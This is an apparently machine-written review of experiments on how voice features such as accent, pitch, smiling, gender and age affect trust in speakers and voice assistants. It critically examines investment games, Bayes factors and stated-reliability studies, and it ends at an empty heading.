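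In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), political messages that an AI customised for each person were no more persuasive than one generic message. So knowing something about a person doesn't guarantee more influence over them. Tailoring a voice may work differently, since people can notice a tailored argument more easily than a tailored voice.

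The benefit also depends on how often the company picks the right voice for a customer. In the two-voice example, perfect targeting raises sales from 5% to 6%, but picking the right voice for only 60% of customers raises them to just 5.2%. If the two voices differ less, even perfect targeting can add very little. Companies could measure the gain by randomly giving some customers the voice predicted to suit them and the rest the single voice that works best overall.

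## Do voice effects disappear once listeners see how the speaker behaves?

Once listeners can see how a speaker behaves, that evidence usually matters far more than the voice, but it doesn't always remove the voice's effect. In the experiments on shopping, politics and diagnosis, people had little chance to learn whether the speaker deserved their trust. Players in repeated investment games can learn this because they see every return.

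Three papers that used such games had different results. In one, a cheerful voice made no detectable difference. In another, the voice players favoured depended on whether their partners were generous or mean. In the third, partners with a standard British accent had a small advantage that did not detectably fade over 20 rounds.

These papers varied how cheerful a voice sounded, its accent, and whether it sounded human or robotic. None compared male with female voices, so they are only indirect evidence about how experience affects gender bias. A separate game in Ilaria Torre's doctoral thesis made that comparison.

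### A cheerful voice and a neutral one

Knight and colleagues randomly assigned each of 80 British players to a generous or mean partner with a cheerful or neutral voice, so there were 20 players for each combination. Both voices belonged to the same man, and pilot listeners had found the cheerful one more trustworthy. Before each of the 20 rounds, players heard him say a phrase of no more than five syllables. They then sent between 1 and 10 units. These are the average sums they sent:

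| Partner's behaviour | Cheerful voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.46 |

Players sent generous partners about 7.6 units per round and mean ones about 4.2. Players with a generous partner sent more in the second half of the game than in rounds 2 to 5, as they learned that investing paid. Those with a mean partner seem to have cut back within the first few rounds, since their average did not change significantly after that.

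Players did not reduce their investments in a mean partner as far as they should have if they cared only about money. A mean partner returned 60% of the investment on average, so sending four units lost a player 1.6, while sending the minimum of one would have lost only 0.4. Even clear evidence about a partner's behaviour did not fully determine what players did, so the voice could still have had some influence.

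The voice made no significant difference, which could mean either that it had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Knight and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which here are the probability of the observed investments if voice mattered, divided by their probability if it did not. A value of 3 means that the data are three times as likely if voice mattered, and a value of 0.33 means that they are three times as likely if it did not. The researchers treated anything between 0.33 and 3 as inconclusive.

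For average investments over the whole game, the Bayes factor was 0.096, so the data were about ten times as likely if voice did not matter. Someone who had considered both explanations equally likely beforehand would put the chance that voice mattered at about 9%. For investments over the course of the game, from round 2 onwards, the Bayes factor was 0.016, which would put that chance at less than 2% from the same starting point.

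The first-round result was less clear. Players who heard the cheerful voice sent an average of 6.15 units, compared with 5.70 for the neutral voice, and the Bayes factor was 0.340, just inside the inconclusive range. Only the first round tested the voice alone, before players had seen how the speaker behaved. An experiment must show an initial voice bias before it can show that experience removes it. Knight's results are equally consistent with a small initial bias that vanished and with a voice that never affected investments.

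The strong Bayes factors also don't rule out a small lasting effect. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the "voice matters" hypothesis predicts, and a hypothesis that allows for large effects gets little support when the observed difference is close to zero. With generous and mean partners combined, players gave the cheerful voice 0.2 units less per round than the neutral one, with a margin of error of about 1.2 units because players differed so much from one another. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 units less to one unit more for the cheerful voice.

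### Rewarding and punishing a trusted voice

Torre, Goslin and colleagues (2018) argue in *Trust in artificial voices* that experience can reverse a voice's effect instead of removing it, which they call a congruency effect. When a speaker who sounds trustworthy also behaves well, listeners trust the speaker even more because their first impression was confirmed. If the speaker behaves badly, listeners feel deceived and punish the speaker more than they would someone who had never sounded trustworthy. A driver might be angrier about wrong directions from a reassuring voice than from one that had always sounded unreliable.

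Their evidence comes from three experiments. In one, 44 British players met partners with two accents, each recorded by one man. One accent was the standard accent of southern England, which British people tend to consider prestigious. The other was a Liverpool accent, which had done badly in earlier surveys of trust. Another experiment used a Birmingham accent instead of the Liverpool one, with two women for each accent and 108 players. Players in both had £8 to invest in each round, and these are the average sums they sent:

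| Game and partner's behaviour | Standard accent | Regional accent |
|---|---|---|
| Liverpool game, generous | £6.34 | £5.30 |
| Liverpool game, mean | £2.14 | £3.06 |
| Birmingham game, generous | £5.81 | £5.46 |
| Birmingham game, mean | £3.05 | £3.56 |

In both games, players sent more to partners with the standard accent when those partners were generous, and more to partners with the regional accent when they were mean. In the Liverpool game these opposite effects cancelled out, so the average over both kinds of behaviour showed no effect of accent.

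The Liverpool result is less certain than it looks because of how the experiment paired accents with behaviour. According to Torre's thesis, each player met one accent behaving generously and the other behaving meanly, so the players who met the generous standard-accented partner also met the mean Liverpool one. These players sent an average of £4.70 per round over their two games, while those with the opposite pairings sent £3.72.

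If one group of players was more willing to invest than the other, that difference alone would produce the whole congruency pattern, including both the apparent reward for good behaviour and the apparent punishment for bad behaviour. These two effects are therefore not separate pieces of evidence. If the researchers assigned players at random, chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large difference between the groups (p = .007).

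The punishment may also have been partly a refusal to forgive. The thesis lists the partners' returns for each round, which came in the same order for every player. Mean partners returned an average of 45% of the investment in the first ten rounds and 75% in the last ten, so they seemed to improve. Players responded by sending more to the mean Liverpool partner in the second half of the game, but not to the mean standard-accented one. If this difference is real, bad behaviour may damage trust for longer when people expected to trust the voice.

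### Trouble with the other two experiments

The Birmingham game had a technical fault. The 2018 paper describes the speakers as balanced across conditions, but Torre reports in the thesis that one Birmingham woman was always generous and the other always mean. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of the accent from that of the two voices.

Pitch could explain the pattern instead. The Birmingham woman who was always generous had the lowest-pitched voice of the four speakers, and the one who was always mean had the highest. Players in Torre's other games tended to send more money to speakers with higher voices. That tendency alone would lead players to send less to the generous Birmingham woman than to the standard-accented speakers, and more to the mean one, as happened here.

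In the remaining experiment, 120 people played against Nao, a small humanoid robot. It spoke with recordings of two women with standard accents, either in their natural voices or in a "robotic" version that the researchers made by flattening the melody of the speech and adding a filter. Each player heard only one kind of voice but played two games, one against a generous robot and one against a mean one. Between games, the experimenter took the robot away and changed its T-shirt so that players would think they were meeting a different robot.

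Players sent an average of 8.13 out of 10 units to the generous robot and 4.5 to the mean one. They sent slightly more to the generous robot when it had the robotic voice, but this difference was not quite significant (p = .068). With the mean robot, the voice made no difference overall, but in the second half of the game players sent more when it had the natural voice.

Torre and colleagues interpret this as another congruency effect. In the thesis, Torre suggests that a robotic voice made a good first impression because it suited the robot's body, and that players punished the robot when it disappointed them. Another possible explanation in the thesis is that players sent money to a mean robot to persuade it to cooperate, and felt that a robot with a human voice was more likely to respond. In that case, they would have sent the money more because they hoped to change the robot's behaviour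 than because they trusted it.

To test for a congruency effect properly, researchers need to know in advance which voice sounds more trustworthy. Otherwise, they can explain almost any pattern by deciding afterwards which voice must have made the better impression. In the Liverpool game, the researchers relied on earlier surveys about accents. But their own players sent similar sums to speakers with either accent in the first round, and only four of the 44 could say where the Liverpool speaker came from.

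Research on faces gives some support to the idea. Torre and colleagues cite an experiment in which people borrowed money from lenders who looked trustworthy or untrustworthy. Participants later remembered best the trustworthy-looking lenders who had charged high interest. People may therefore pay special attention to those who turn out worse than they look. However, remembering these lenders better does not necessarily mean trusting them less.

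### An accent that kept its advantage

The four-accent game that Torre and colleagues published in 2023 had a stronger design, with three women for each accent and 83 players who each met all four accents. Two of a player's partners were generous and two were mean. These are the average sums players sent, out of £8 per round:

| Accent | Generous partner | Mean partner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | £6.29 | £2.72 | £4.55 |
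| Plymouth | £6.01 | £2.41 | £4.17 |
| London | £5.98 | £2.45 | £4.26 |
| Birmingham | £6.29 | £2.09 | £4.14 |

Behaviour had by far the largest effect, raising the average investment from £2.40 for mean partners to £6.14 for generous ones. The gap also grew as the game went on. But players still sent about 36p more per round to standard-accented partners than to the others.

The researchers found no significant change in the effect of accent over the course of the game (p = .42), even though after 15 rounds players could judge a partner by how much money came back. If accent only affected what players expected from a partner, its influence should have shrunk as they saw more returns. The researchers conclude that people's trust in an accent is separate from the trust they build through experience.

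This conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. A p-value of .42 means that the researchers did not detect any fading, but it doesn't show that the effect stayed the same. They did not report a Bayes factor for this result, so readers can't tell how strongly the data favour a constant effect over a slow decline. The initial advantage was only a few tens of pence, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate decline.

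A lasting effect could also come from liking rather than continued trust in the accent. Players may have liked listening to some partners more and been willing to give up a little money to treat them well. Similarly, O'Connor's students returned more to higher-pitched speakers although they had nothing to gain.

The results also conflict with the earlier congruency effect. In the Liverpool and Birmingham games, players sent less to mean partners with a standard accent than to those with a regional one, but in the four-accent game, mean partners with a standard accent received the most. The Birmingham partners in that game instead showed the pattern that congruency predicts for a trusted voice, tying for the highest investments when generous and receiving the lowest when mean.

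Torre and colleagues suggest that players may have found these particular Birmingham speakers trustworthy at first and then punished them for behaving badly. This is possible, because the earlier game used different speakers. However, the same players rated other women with these accents after the game, and Birmingham scored lowest of the four for trustworthiness. The researchers have now used the congruency effect to explain both results where a Birmingham accent was distrusted and results where it was trusted. Without a separate measure of first impressions, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

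What players learned about one speaker did not seem to carry over to others. Having had a generous partner did not significantly raise their ratings of new speakers with the same accent (p = .19). In the Liverpool game, by contrast, players rated the voices they had heard, and gave generous partners 5.05 out of 7 for trustworthiness and mean ones 4.00. Accent made no significant difference to those ratings. People may therefore change their opinion of a particular voice quite readily while keeping their stereotypes about similar voices.

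### When a pleasant voice softens bad behaviour

The congruency effect predicts that speakers whose voices make a good first impression will lose more trust when they behave badly. The results of two of Torre's games were closer to the opposite.

In the game with artificially raised and lowered voices, players sent more money to higher voices from the first round, which is direct evidence that these voices made a better first impression. Under the congruency effect, mean partners with high voices should then have lost this advantage or done worse than mean partners with low voices, but they received more money. Among generous partners, pitch made no significant difference. A higher voice therefore seems to have helped mainly when the partner's behaviour gave players a reason to stop investing.

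This game also compared a man's voice with a woman's. Torre found that players sent more to the woman overall (p = .031), and that this did not depend on the player's own gender, although only 20 of the 120 players were men. Torre detected no difference between the voices in the first round, before players had seen any returns. So experience did not remove a gender bias, and the bias may have emerged during the game. However, each player made only two first-round decisions, one for each voice, so a first-round test could easily miss a small difference. The game also used only one speaker of each gender, so the preference may not have been about gender.

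In the other game, the one with the Birmingham accent, the speakers also recorded their lines in both an ordinary voice and a smiling one. To produce the smiling voice, the researchers showed them funny videos and asked them to sound amused. Players sent an average of £4.58 to smiling voices and £4.38 to ordinary ones. The difference was significant for mean partners but not for generous ones. Among mean partners with a standard accent, smiling raised the average from £2.84 to £3.27.

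After the game, players also rated smiling partners as more honest and sincere than unsmiling ones (4.61 versus 4.09 out of 7), and the difference did not depend on how the partner had behaved. *If your device could smile* (2020), by Torre, Goslin and White, concludes that a smiling voice increases trust even when the speaker proves untrustworthy.

The evidence for this benefit is not very strong. When Torre analysed only the standard-accented speakers, which avoided the problem with the Birmingham recordings, smiling had no significant effect. The tests that compared smiling voices within each kind of behaviour also treated more than 2,000 decisions as independent, although each player made 20 of them per game. This makes small differences look more certain than they are.

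If the effect is real, it is more worrying for voice assistant users than the congruency effect would be. Under the congruency effect, giving a poor assistant a trustworthy voice would eventually hurt the company, because disappointed users would turn against the assistant more strongly. A voice that softens disappointment would instead help a poor assistant keep its users for longer.

### Why the results disagree

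Knight's cheerful voice was similar to Torre's smiling voice, but only the smiling voice attracted more money. Knight and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference.

One possible explanation is that accents carry stereotypes about class and region, while Knight's single speaker had the same standard accent in both conditions. Stereotypes could explain the lasting advantage of the standard accent in the four-accent game, even if players couldn't name the accents they heard. About 66% of players identified the standard accent, but only one player identified the London accent. Accent stereotypes can't explain why generous partners with Birmingham accents did as well as those with the standard accent. They also can't explain the effects of smiling or pitch, which were tested by changing the same speakers' voices.

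What the speakers said may matter too. Knight's man said only things like "Hello, get ready", which had nothing to do with whether he would return the money. Torre's speakers talked about the game and asked players to trust them. In one set of sentences, the partner said "I promise that I will not let you down" in the third round. A mean partner then returned 60% of the investment in that round and nothing in the next. Players could feel reassured or betrayed by a promise like that in a way they could not by a greeting. Torre doubts that the promises changed much, because players followed the returns rather than the words. But promises could still affect how players reacted to a particular voice, even if the money mattered more.

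Torre's sentences also gave players more time to form an impression. Each had about 17 syllables, so it lasted around four seconds, while Knight's phrases lasted less than a second and a half. Over 20 rounds, Torre's players heard well over a minute of speech and Knight's heard about half a minute.

All of Torre's speakers used the same kinds of sentences, so the promises and longer sentences cannot by themselves explain the differences between voices. They could contribute only in combination with the voice, for example if a promise sounded more sincere in a smiling voice. Researchers could test this by recording one person saying both neutral phrases and promises, each in a cheerful and a neutral voice. The answer matters for assistants because they usually talk about the task in hand, which makes them more like Torre's partners than Knight's.

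The studies also differ in how many speakers they used. Knight's team used one man so that only his manner would change. Torre's accent games compared different people, who also differed in ways other than accent. In the Birmingham game, players sent one standard-accented woman £4.76 on average and the other £4.11. That 65p gap is larger than either of the gaps between accents in that game. Some of the apparent effect of accent may therefore come from individual voices, especially in the Liverpool game, which had only one speaker for each accent. Individual voices don't explain the effect of smiling, because the same women recorded both styles.

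A contrast between voices may also matter, since most of Torre's players met partners with different voices, while each of Knight's players heard only one. Torre could check this by analysing only each player's first game. But the robot experiment suggests that a voice effect doesn't always require contrast, because each player heard either natural or robotic speech, not both, and players still gave the robotic voice more money overall.

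Knight's two voices may also have been too alike, since their trustworthiness ratings were only about one point apart. Knight and colleagues estimate that ratings typically ranged over about 3.3 points in an experiment on faces that used the same kind of game. They add that it may be hard to make one person's voice sound both very trustworthy and very untrustworthy by changing only the speaker's mood. This could explain why faces affect investments more than Knight's voices did. It does not explain why Torre's smiling voices had an effect, because those were also recordings of the same people in two moods.

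The results may also be compatible. The smiling voice attracted 20p more out of £8, equivalent to a quarter of a unit in Knight's game. With a margin of error of 1.2 units, Knight's experiment had almost no chance of detecting such a small difference. It could not rule out a congruency effect either. Knight's cheerful partner did slightly better than the neutral one when generous and slightly worse when mean, as a congruency effect would produce. This pattern was not significant, but with only 20 players for each combination, even an effect as large relative to the stakes as the one in the Liverpool game would lie within the margin of error.

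## How much evidence does it take to outweigh a voice?

In the investment games, a modest improvement in a partner's behaviour would probably have made up for a less trusted voice. Researchers have rarely measured this trade-off directly, but the published results allow a rough estimate.

### Voice and behaviour on one scale

In the four-accent game, players sent generous partners £3.74 more per round than mean ones, which is 47% of the £8 they could send. The largest gap between two accents, the standard one and Birmingham, was 41p, or 5%, so behaviour mattered about nine times as much as accent.

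Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues made a similar comparison for faces in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (2012). They used software to make a trustworthy-looking and an untrustworthy-looking version of each computer-generated face. Players who saw only the face sent 18 more units, out of 100, to the trustworthy-looking version. Among other players who also saw a summary of the partner's past behaviour, the gap was only 3 units, while partners with a good history received 47 more units than those with a bad one.

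The table gives each effect as a share of the most a player could send:

| Game | What differed | Effect of voice or face | Effect of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torre and colleagues | Standard or Birmingham accent | 5% | 47% |
| Knight and colleagues | Cheerful or neutral voice | −2% (not significant) | 34% |
| Rezlescu and colleagues | Trustworthy or untrustworthy face, with history shown | 3% | 47% |

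These comparisons depend on how different the researchers made the partners. Two competing assistants would rarely differ as much in quality as the generous and mean partners did, so voice could matter more when people choose between them.

A more useful measure is how much extra return would offset an accent. In the four-accent game, generous partners returned about 120 percentage points more than mean ones and attracted £3.74 more in investment, or about 3p per point. If investments rise steadily with returns, a partner with a Birmingham accent would have had to return about 13p more for every pound invested to close the 41p gap with a partner who had the standard accent.

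The rate was probably not constant, because the two accents tied when partners were generous. When partners were stingy, those with the standard accent received 63p more than those with the Birmingham accent, a difference worth about 20 points. Although 63p is only 8% of the stake, it is a 30% increase on what the stingy Birmingham partners received.

### Could Knight's game have missed an effect this small?

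The accent gap would be about 0.5 units on Knight's 10-unit scale, well inside the 95% interval for the effect of the cheerful voice (−1.4 to +1.0 units). That interval is based on the standard deviations Knight and colleagues published for their four groups.

That interval is probably too wide. The published standard deviations, about 2.6 units on average, seem to describe investments in single rounds, which vary more than a player's average over 20 rounds. The test comparing generous and mean partners implies a standard deviation of about 1.65 for players' averages. Using that figure narrows the interval to between −0.9 and +0.5. An effect as large as the accent gap is barely inside this range, while the smiling voice's advantage, equivalent to 0.25 units, is still well inside it.

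The narrower estimate also makes a large congruency effect less likely. In the Liverpool game, the standard accent's advantage among generous partners and its disadvantage among mean ones add up to £1.96, or about 2.5 units on Knight's scale. The same sum in Knight's game is 0.5 units, with a margin of error of about 1.5. Knight's result rules out an effect as large as the Liverpool game's, but not a much smaller one.

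The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Torre and colleagues call the influence of vocal stereotypes "irrepressible", while Knight's team report no effect of voice, but a small effect could easily produce both results. If the cheerful voice attracted 0.5 units more, Knight's experiment had about a 25% chance of detecting the difference and would have needed about 325 players for an 80% chance. However, accent and cheerfulness are different features, so we have no particular reason to expect their effects to be equal.

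### What the Bayes factors tested

Knight's Bayes factors seem to be evidence against even a small effect, but a Bayes factor depends on which alternative the researchers compare with "no effect", as Dienes (2014) explains in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*.

Many researchers use a default alternative hypothesis in Bayesian tests that allows for large effects. Simonsohn (2015), in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*, argues that this tests whether an effect is zero or "biggish", so small effects tend to look like zero. In one experiment, showing Facebook users pictures of friends who had voted raised voting by 0.39%. The increase was statistically significant, but the default test favoured no effect by 35 to 1.

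Knight's team used a standard software package and don't mention changing its defaults. Their alternative also let voice matter on its own and in combination with the partner's behaviour. For investments over the course of the game, where the Bayes factor was 0.016, it also let these effects change over time. An alternative that allows so many patterns predicts none of them strongly, so it does badly when the data show little effect of any kind.

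Dienes describes a method for testing a more specific prediction. Suppose the cheerful voice can only increase investments, typically by about 0.5 units. With the narrower margin of error, Knight's results give a Bayes factor of about 0.44. The data still favour no effect, but only by about 2.3 to 1, a ratio that Knight and colleagues treat as inconclusive. Their experiment is good evidence against a large effect of voice but weak evidence against one the size of the accent gap.

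### How quickly a first guess should fade

A simple model can show how much evidence would outweigh a voice if the voice affected only a listener's first guess about reliability. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose people expect an assistant with a plain voice to be right 60% of the time and one with a trusted voice to be right 70% of the time, and that these initial expectations carry as much weight as five observations. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) describes a common way to model this, which treats each expectation as imagined past successes and failures. The plain voice starts with 3 successes and 2 failures, and the trusted voice with 3.5 successes and 1.5 failures.

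Listeners then add what they observe. If each assistant gets 18 out of 20 answers right, the plain voice has 21 successes in 25, or 0.84, and the trusted voice has 21.5 in 25, or 0.86. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. It would shrink by the same amount if both got 18 answers wrong, because the gap depends only on how many answers listeners have seen.

In this example, the trusted voice is worth half a success. An assistant with the plain voice would overtake it by getting just one more answer right out of the 20. The voice would matter much more if people held their first guess more firmly:

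| Weight of the first guess | Gap at the start | After 5 answers | After 20 answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 20 observations | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 100 observations | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.05 |

People's trust in machines seems to roughly follow this kind of rule. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, applied a similar model to 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that looked for threats. The drones were right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Using each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models.

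The model fit some people poorly. Some people's trust swung far more than it predicted, and four people reported almost no trust throughout, however well the drones did. For people like those four, no realistic amount of evidence would outweigh a bad first impression. The study also did not examine voice, so it supports the general rule but doesn't show how much a voice affects trust.

### When an effect does not fade

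If accent affected only players' first guesses, its effect in the four-accent game should have faded over the rounds. Suppose a first guess carried as much weight as five observations, and investments rose in proportion to expected returns. An investment gap between accents that averaged 41p over 20 rounds would then have started at about 97p and ended at about 20p. Torre and colleagues detected no decline. They could have missed a gentle decline more easily than a fall of almost four-fifths.

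Players reacted strongly to their partners' behaviour, sending generous partners more and mean partners less as the game went on. A first guess firm enough to preserve the accent gap for 20 rounds would probably have made them slower to react. If the gap really did last, accent probably affected something besides the first guess.

A voice may change how people react to each success or failure. Guo and Yang found that failures usually changed trust more than successes did, so their model weights them differently. In the model, trust settles after many trials at a level that depends on the machine's reliability and these weights, and no longer on the person's initial trust.

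Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time. If each failure counts twice as much as a success, trust settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2 × 0.1), or about 0.82. If a pleasant voice makes people more forgiving, so that each failure counts only 1.5 times as much as a success, trust settles at about 0.86. That gap would remain however many answers people heard. Greater forgiveness would also fit the results of the games in which higher and smiling voices helped mainly when partners were mean.

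Players may also have kept sending money to voices they liked, regardless of what they expected to get back. A third possibility is that hearing the voice before every round kept renewing the first impression. But a first impression may not need repetition to last. Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae (2017) found that descriptions of a partner's behaviour influenced trust even when people saw them only once. This was true even though people also responded to how the partner actually behaved.

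Researchers could separate these explanations by asking players to predict each return before they invest. If the predictions for two voices converged but the investments did not, liking would be the better explanation. If the predictions continued to differ, the voice would be affecting what players learned. Switching a partner's voice halfway through the game would show whether the effect depends on continuing to hear the original voice.

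### The price of a lower voice

In a voting experiment, Cinar and Kıbrıs measured how much better a higher-pitched candidate's policy had to be before voters stopped favouring a lower-pitched rival. They call this amount the persistence of the bias, and calculate it by dividing the appeal of the lower voice by the appeal of each unit of improvement in policy. For example, if a lower voice added 10 points to a candidate's appeal and every 100 lira of promised spending added 2, the persistence would be 500 lira.

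In the experiment, 185 students in Turkey heard pairs of candidates promise a yearly amount of public spending per person, on health for some participants and on education for others. Both voices in a pair came from the same speaker, and software made one about 40 hertz higher than the other. The higher-pitched candidate always promised 10,000 lira, while the lower-pitched one promised between 9,000 and 10,000, in steps of 200. Each participant voted on 18 pairs and heard candidates of only one gender.

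When the promises were identical, the lower-pitched candidate won 69% of the votes between men and 60% of those between women. Between men, this advantage almost disappeared once the higher-pitched candidate promised 200 lira more, about $29 at the time. Between women, the lower-pitched candidate still won significantly more than half of the votes when her rival promised 800 lira more, and the vote was close to even only at 1,000 lira. Cinar and Kıbrıs therefore describe the bias as five times as persistent for women.

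Pitch made less difference for women than for men when the promises were equal, so the greater persistence of its effect for women must come from how voters responded to the promises. Dividing each initial advantage by the amount that offset it gives about 10 percentage points of votes per 100 lira for men and about 1 point for women. Cinar and Kıbrıs suggest that voters take men's policy statements more seriously. If so, a woman with a higher voice is at a disadvantage less because of her voice than because voters give her promises little weight.

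The fivefold figure is imprecise. The researchers treated the bias as offset once the lower-pitched candidate's share was no longer significantly above 50%, but a share of 53% might have passed that test. They also tested differences only in steps of 200 lira, so the true amount for men could be well below 200, which would make the ratio larger. The evidence is stronger that men and women differ than that the ratio is exactly five. At a difference of 200 lira, lower-pitched men won 12 percentage points fewer votes than lower-pitched women, although they had won 9 points more when the promises were equal.

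An even vote also doesn't mean that each voter was indifferent. Half might have followed the voice and half the money, or many might have ignored a difference of a few hundred lira and chosen at random. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the lower-pitched candidate never promised more than the higher-pitched one, and no pair had equal pitch and different promises. The experiment was not preregistered.

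We can infer little about assistants from these amounts. Voters compared two voices, while most people hear one assistant at a time. Voters may also have wanted a leader who sounded strong, and they rated lower voices as more competent. Most importantly, a promise to spend money is not evidence of reliability. Voters could reasonably doubt that either candidate would keep it, which would weaken the promise's influence and make the effect of voice seem harder to outweigh.

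The method would transfer well to voice assistants, though. Researchers could ask people to choose between two assistants with different voices and known accuracy, then vary the accuracy of each until the choices split evenly. The difference in accuracy at that point would show how many percentage points people would give up for a voice they prefer.

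## Does knowing how reliable an assistant is cancel the effect of its voice?

Knowing how reliable an assistant is does not always cancel the effect of its voice, though few experiments have tested this. In the most direct test, people trusted younger-sounding voices more, and by about the same amount whether the assistant was said to be right 45% or 95% of the time. The voice's gender affected trust mostly when the stated reliability was low or middling, but two experiments had opposite results for which gender people trusted more.

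### Three ways to learn about reliability

Users can judge whether an assistant's advice is right from a displayed track record, errors they have seen, or uncertainty stated in the advice itself, such as when a navigation assistant says the coast road will "probably" be faster.

An assistant's track record is an average over many answers, so even one that is right 94% of the time may have good reason to say it is unsure about today's traffic. That stated uncertainty applies only to the current answer. Seeing an assistant make an error is the most vivid evidence of its reliability, but users often can't spot an error unless they already know the answer or suffer the consequences.

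Research summarised in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people rely more on advice from more accurate systems, whether they read about the accuracy or observe it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that uncertain wording from language models can also change reliance. But a cue can affect trust in an assistant without reducing the effect of its voice.

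### A health assistant that was right 45% or 95% of the time

The most direct test is a Clemson University master's thesis, *User Perceptions and Stereotypic Responses to Gender and Age of Voice Assistants* (Watkins, 2021). In it, 61 students and 51 older adults, whose average age was 71, asked a simulated smart speaker eight health questions, mostly about diabetes. For each question, the screen showed the assistant's past reliability as 45% or 95%, although all its answers were correct. The voice was male or female and sounded younger or older.

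After each answer, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the assistant and how likely they would be to follow its recommendation. The table shows the average scores. Watkins doesn't list the figures for 95%, but they can be calculated from the other published averages.

| Voice | Stated reliability 45% | Stated reliability 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Younger female | 65 | 81 |
| Younger male | 55 | 83 |
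| Older male | 51 | 71 |
| Older female | 45 | 67 |

Stated reliability had the largest effect, raising the average score from 54 to 76. Gender made no significant difference overall. At 45% stated reliability, the younger female voice scored about 10 points higher than the younger male one and significantly higher than every other voice. At 95%, both male voices scored slightly higher than the female voices of the same age. High stated reliability therefore seems to have removed the younger female voice's advantage over the younger male one.

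Stating an assistant's reliability did not remove the advantage of sounding young. Younger voices scored 12 points higher than older ones at a stated reliability of 45% and 13 points higher at 95%. If trust rises steadily with stated reliability, an older voice would have needed a stated reliability about 29 percentage points higher to score as well as a younger one. That is a much larger trade-off than the investment games suggest.

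Differences other than age may explain most of the age gap. To make the older voices, Watkins lowered their pitch and slowed them down, the male voice to 60% of its normal speed and the female voice to 48%. Listeners may have disliked the slow delivery, as listeners in other experiments disliked very slow speech. The younger and older voices were also made from different commercial synthetic voices, so they may have differed in clarity or naturalness.

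### Eight voices with eight different answers

A more serious problem is that each combination of voice and reliability had its own question and answer. At 45% reliability, the younger female voice said that people who feel low should first check their blood glucose, which is cautious and sounds sensible to almost anyone, while the older male voice said that avocados are lowest in carbohydrates. Someone could reasonably be more confident in the blood glucose advice, whichever voice gave it.

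Participants' explanations suggest that this mattered. Watkins sorted participants by the main reason they gave for their ratings, and 42 of the 112 relied on what they already knew about the topic. The younger female voice's advantage at 45% rests on a single answer, so it is weak evidence about gender. The evidence for the age gap is somewhat stronger because it averages four answers for each age, but the younger voices could still have been given more plausible answers. A better experiment would pair every answer with every voice and both reliability figures, using different combinations for different listeners.

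Another 42 people based their ratings on how confident the assistant sounded. Only 25, including seven of the 51 older adults, mentioned its stated reliability. Participants may have used the reliability figure more than they realised, since it changed their average ratings by 22 points. But many evidently treated the sound of the voice as evidence of whether the assistant was right.

If listeners fully believed a displayed figure, the voice should hardly affect their estimate of the assistant's accuracy. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a trusted voice raises a listener's first guess from 60% to 70%, and that the guess carries as much weight as five observed answers. A track record based on 1,000 answers would shrink that gap from 10 percentage points to 0.05. At both levels of reliability in the thesis, the age gap was hundreds of times larger. Either listeners gave the figure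 much less weight than it deserved, or their ratings reflected something besides expected accuracy, such as the plausibility of the answer or how pleasant the voice was.

### Pictures of medical advisers

Watkins had expected people to trust the younger female voice least when reliability was low. That prediction came from an earlier experiment by Richard Pak, who supervised the thesis, with Anne McLaughlin and Brock Bass. *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance* (Pak, 2015) describes the experiment, in which 107 people imagined that they had just been diagnosed with diabetes and judged advice from smartphone apps. Each app showed a younger or older man or woman as the medical adviser and had a stated reliability of 45, 70 or 95%. The advisers had no voices, and their advice was always correct.

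When the pictured adviser looked young, people trusted the man more than the woman only at low reliability (45%). When the adviser looked older, they trusted the man more only at medium reliability (70%). At high reliability (95%), gender made no significant difference for either age.

At a stated reliability of 45%, the published statistical model estimates trust at about 4.2 out of 7 for the young man and 3.5 for the young woman. It also estimates that she would have needed a stated reliability of about 60% to match him. The paper reports that this gender gap accounted for 20% of the relevant variation in trust, but its other figures imply about 2%, so the 20% is probably a misprint.

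Pak and the other researchers expected stereotypes to matter most when reliability was ambiguous, because people then rely on what they already believe. This is plausible, but the experiment isn't a strict test of it. In the introduction, the researchers predict that stereotypes will have no effect when a machine is clearly unreliable. They then treat 45% reliability as ambiguous in the results section, but call it "catastrophically low" in the discussion. If 45% is clearly unreliable, the young woman's disadvantage contradicts their prediction.

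The theory also doesn't explain why people trusted the young woman less than the young man in pictures but preferred the younger female voice in the thesis. Perhaps people imagine a doctor as a man but are used to female smart speakers. Watkins found that how often people used voice assistants did not significantly predict their trust, though this doesn't rule out that people generally associate assistants with women. The different answers in the thesis are a simpler explanation.

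The effects of age also conflicted. People trusted older-looking advisers more overall but older-sounding voices less. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012), an even earlier experiment on diabetes advice, found that a picture of a young woman increased trust among younger adults but not among older ones. Researchers can't assume that a result about faces holds for voices.

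An aid's manner can make up for a sizeable difference in reliability. Pak describes a 2004 experiment by Parasuraman and Miller in which people diagnosed faults in aircraft engines with the help of a polite or rude automated aid. They trusted a polite aid that was 60% reliable as much as a rude one that was 80% reliable, and performed equally well with both. This shows that people don't always put reliability first, but it isn't a voice bias, because politeness changes how an aid interacts with people as well as how it comes across.

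### The missing comparison

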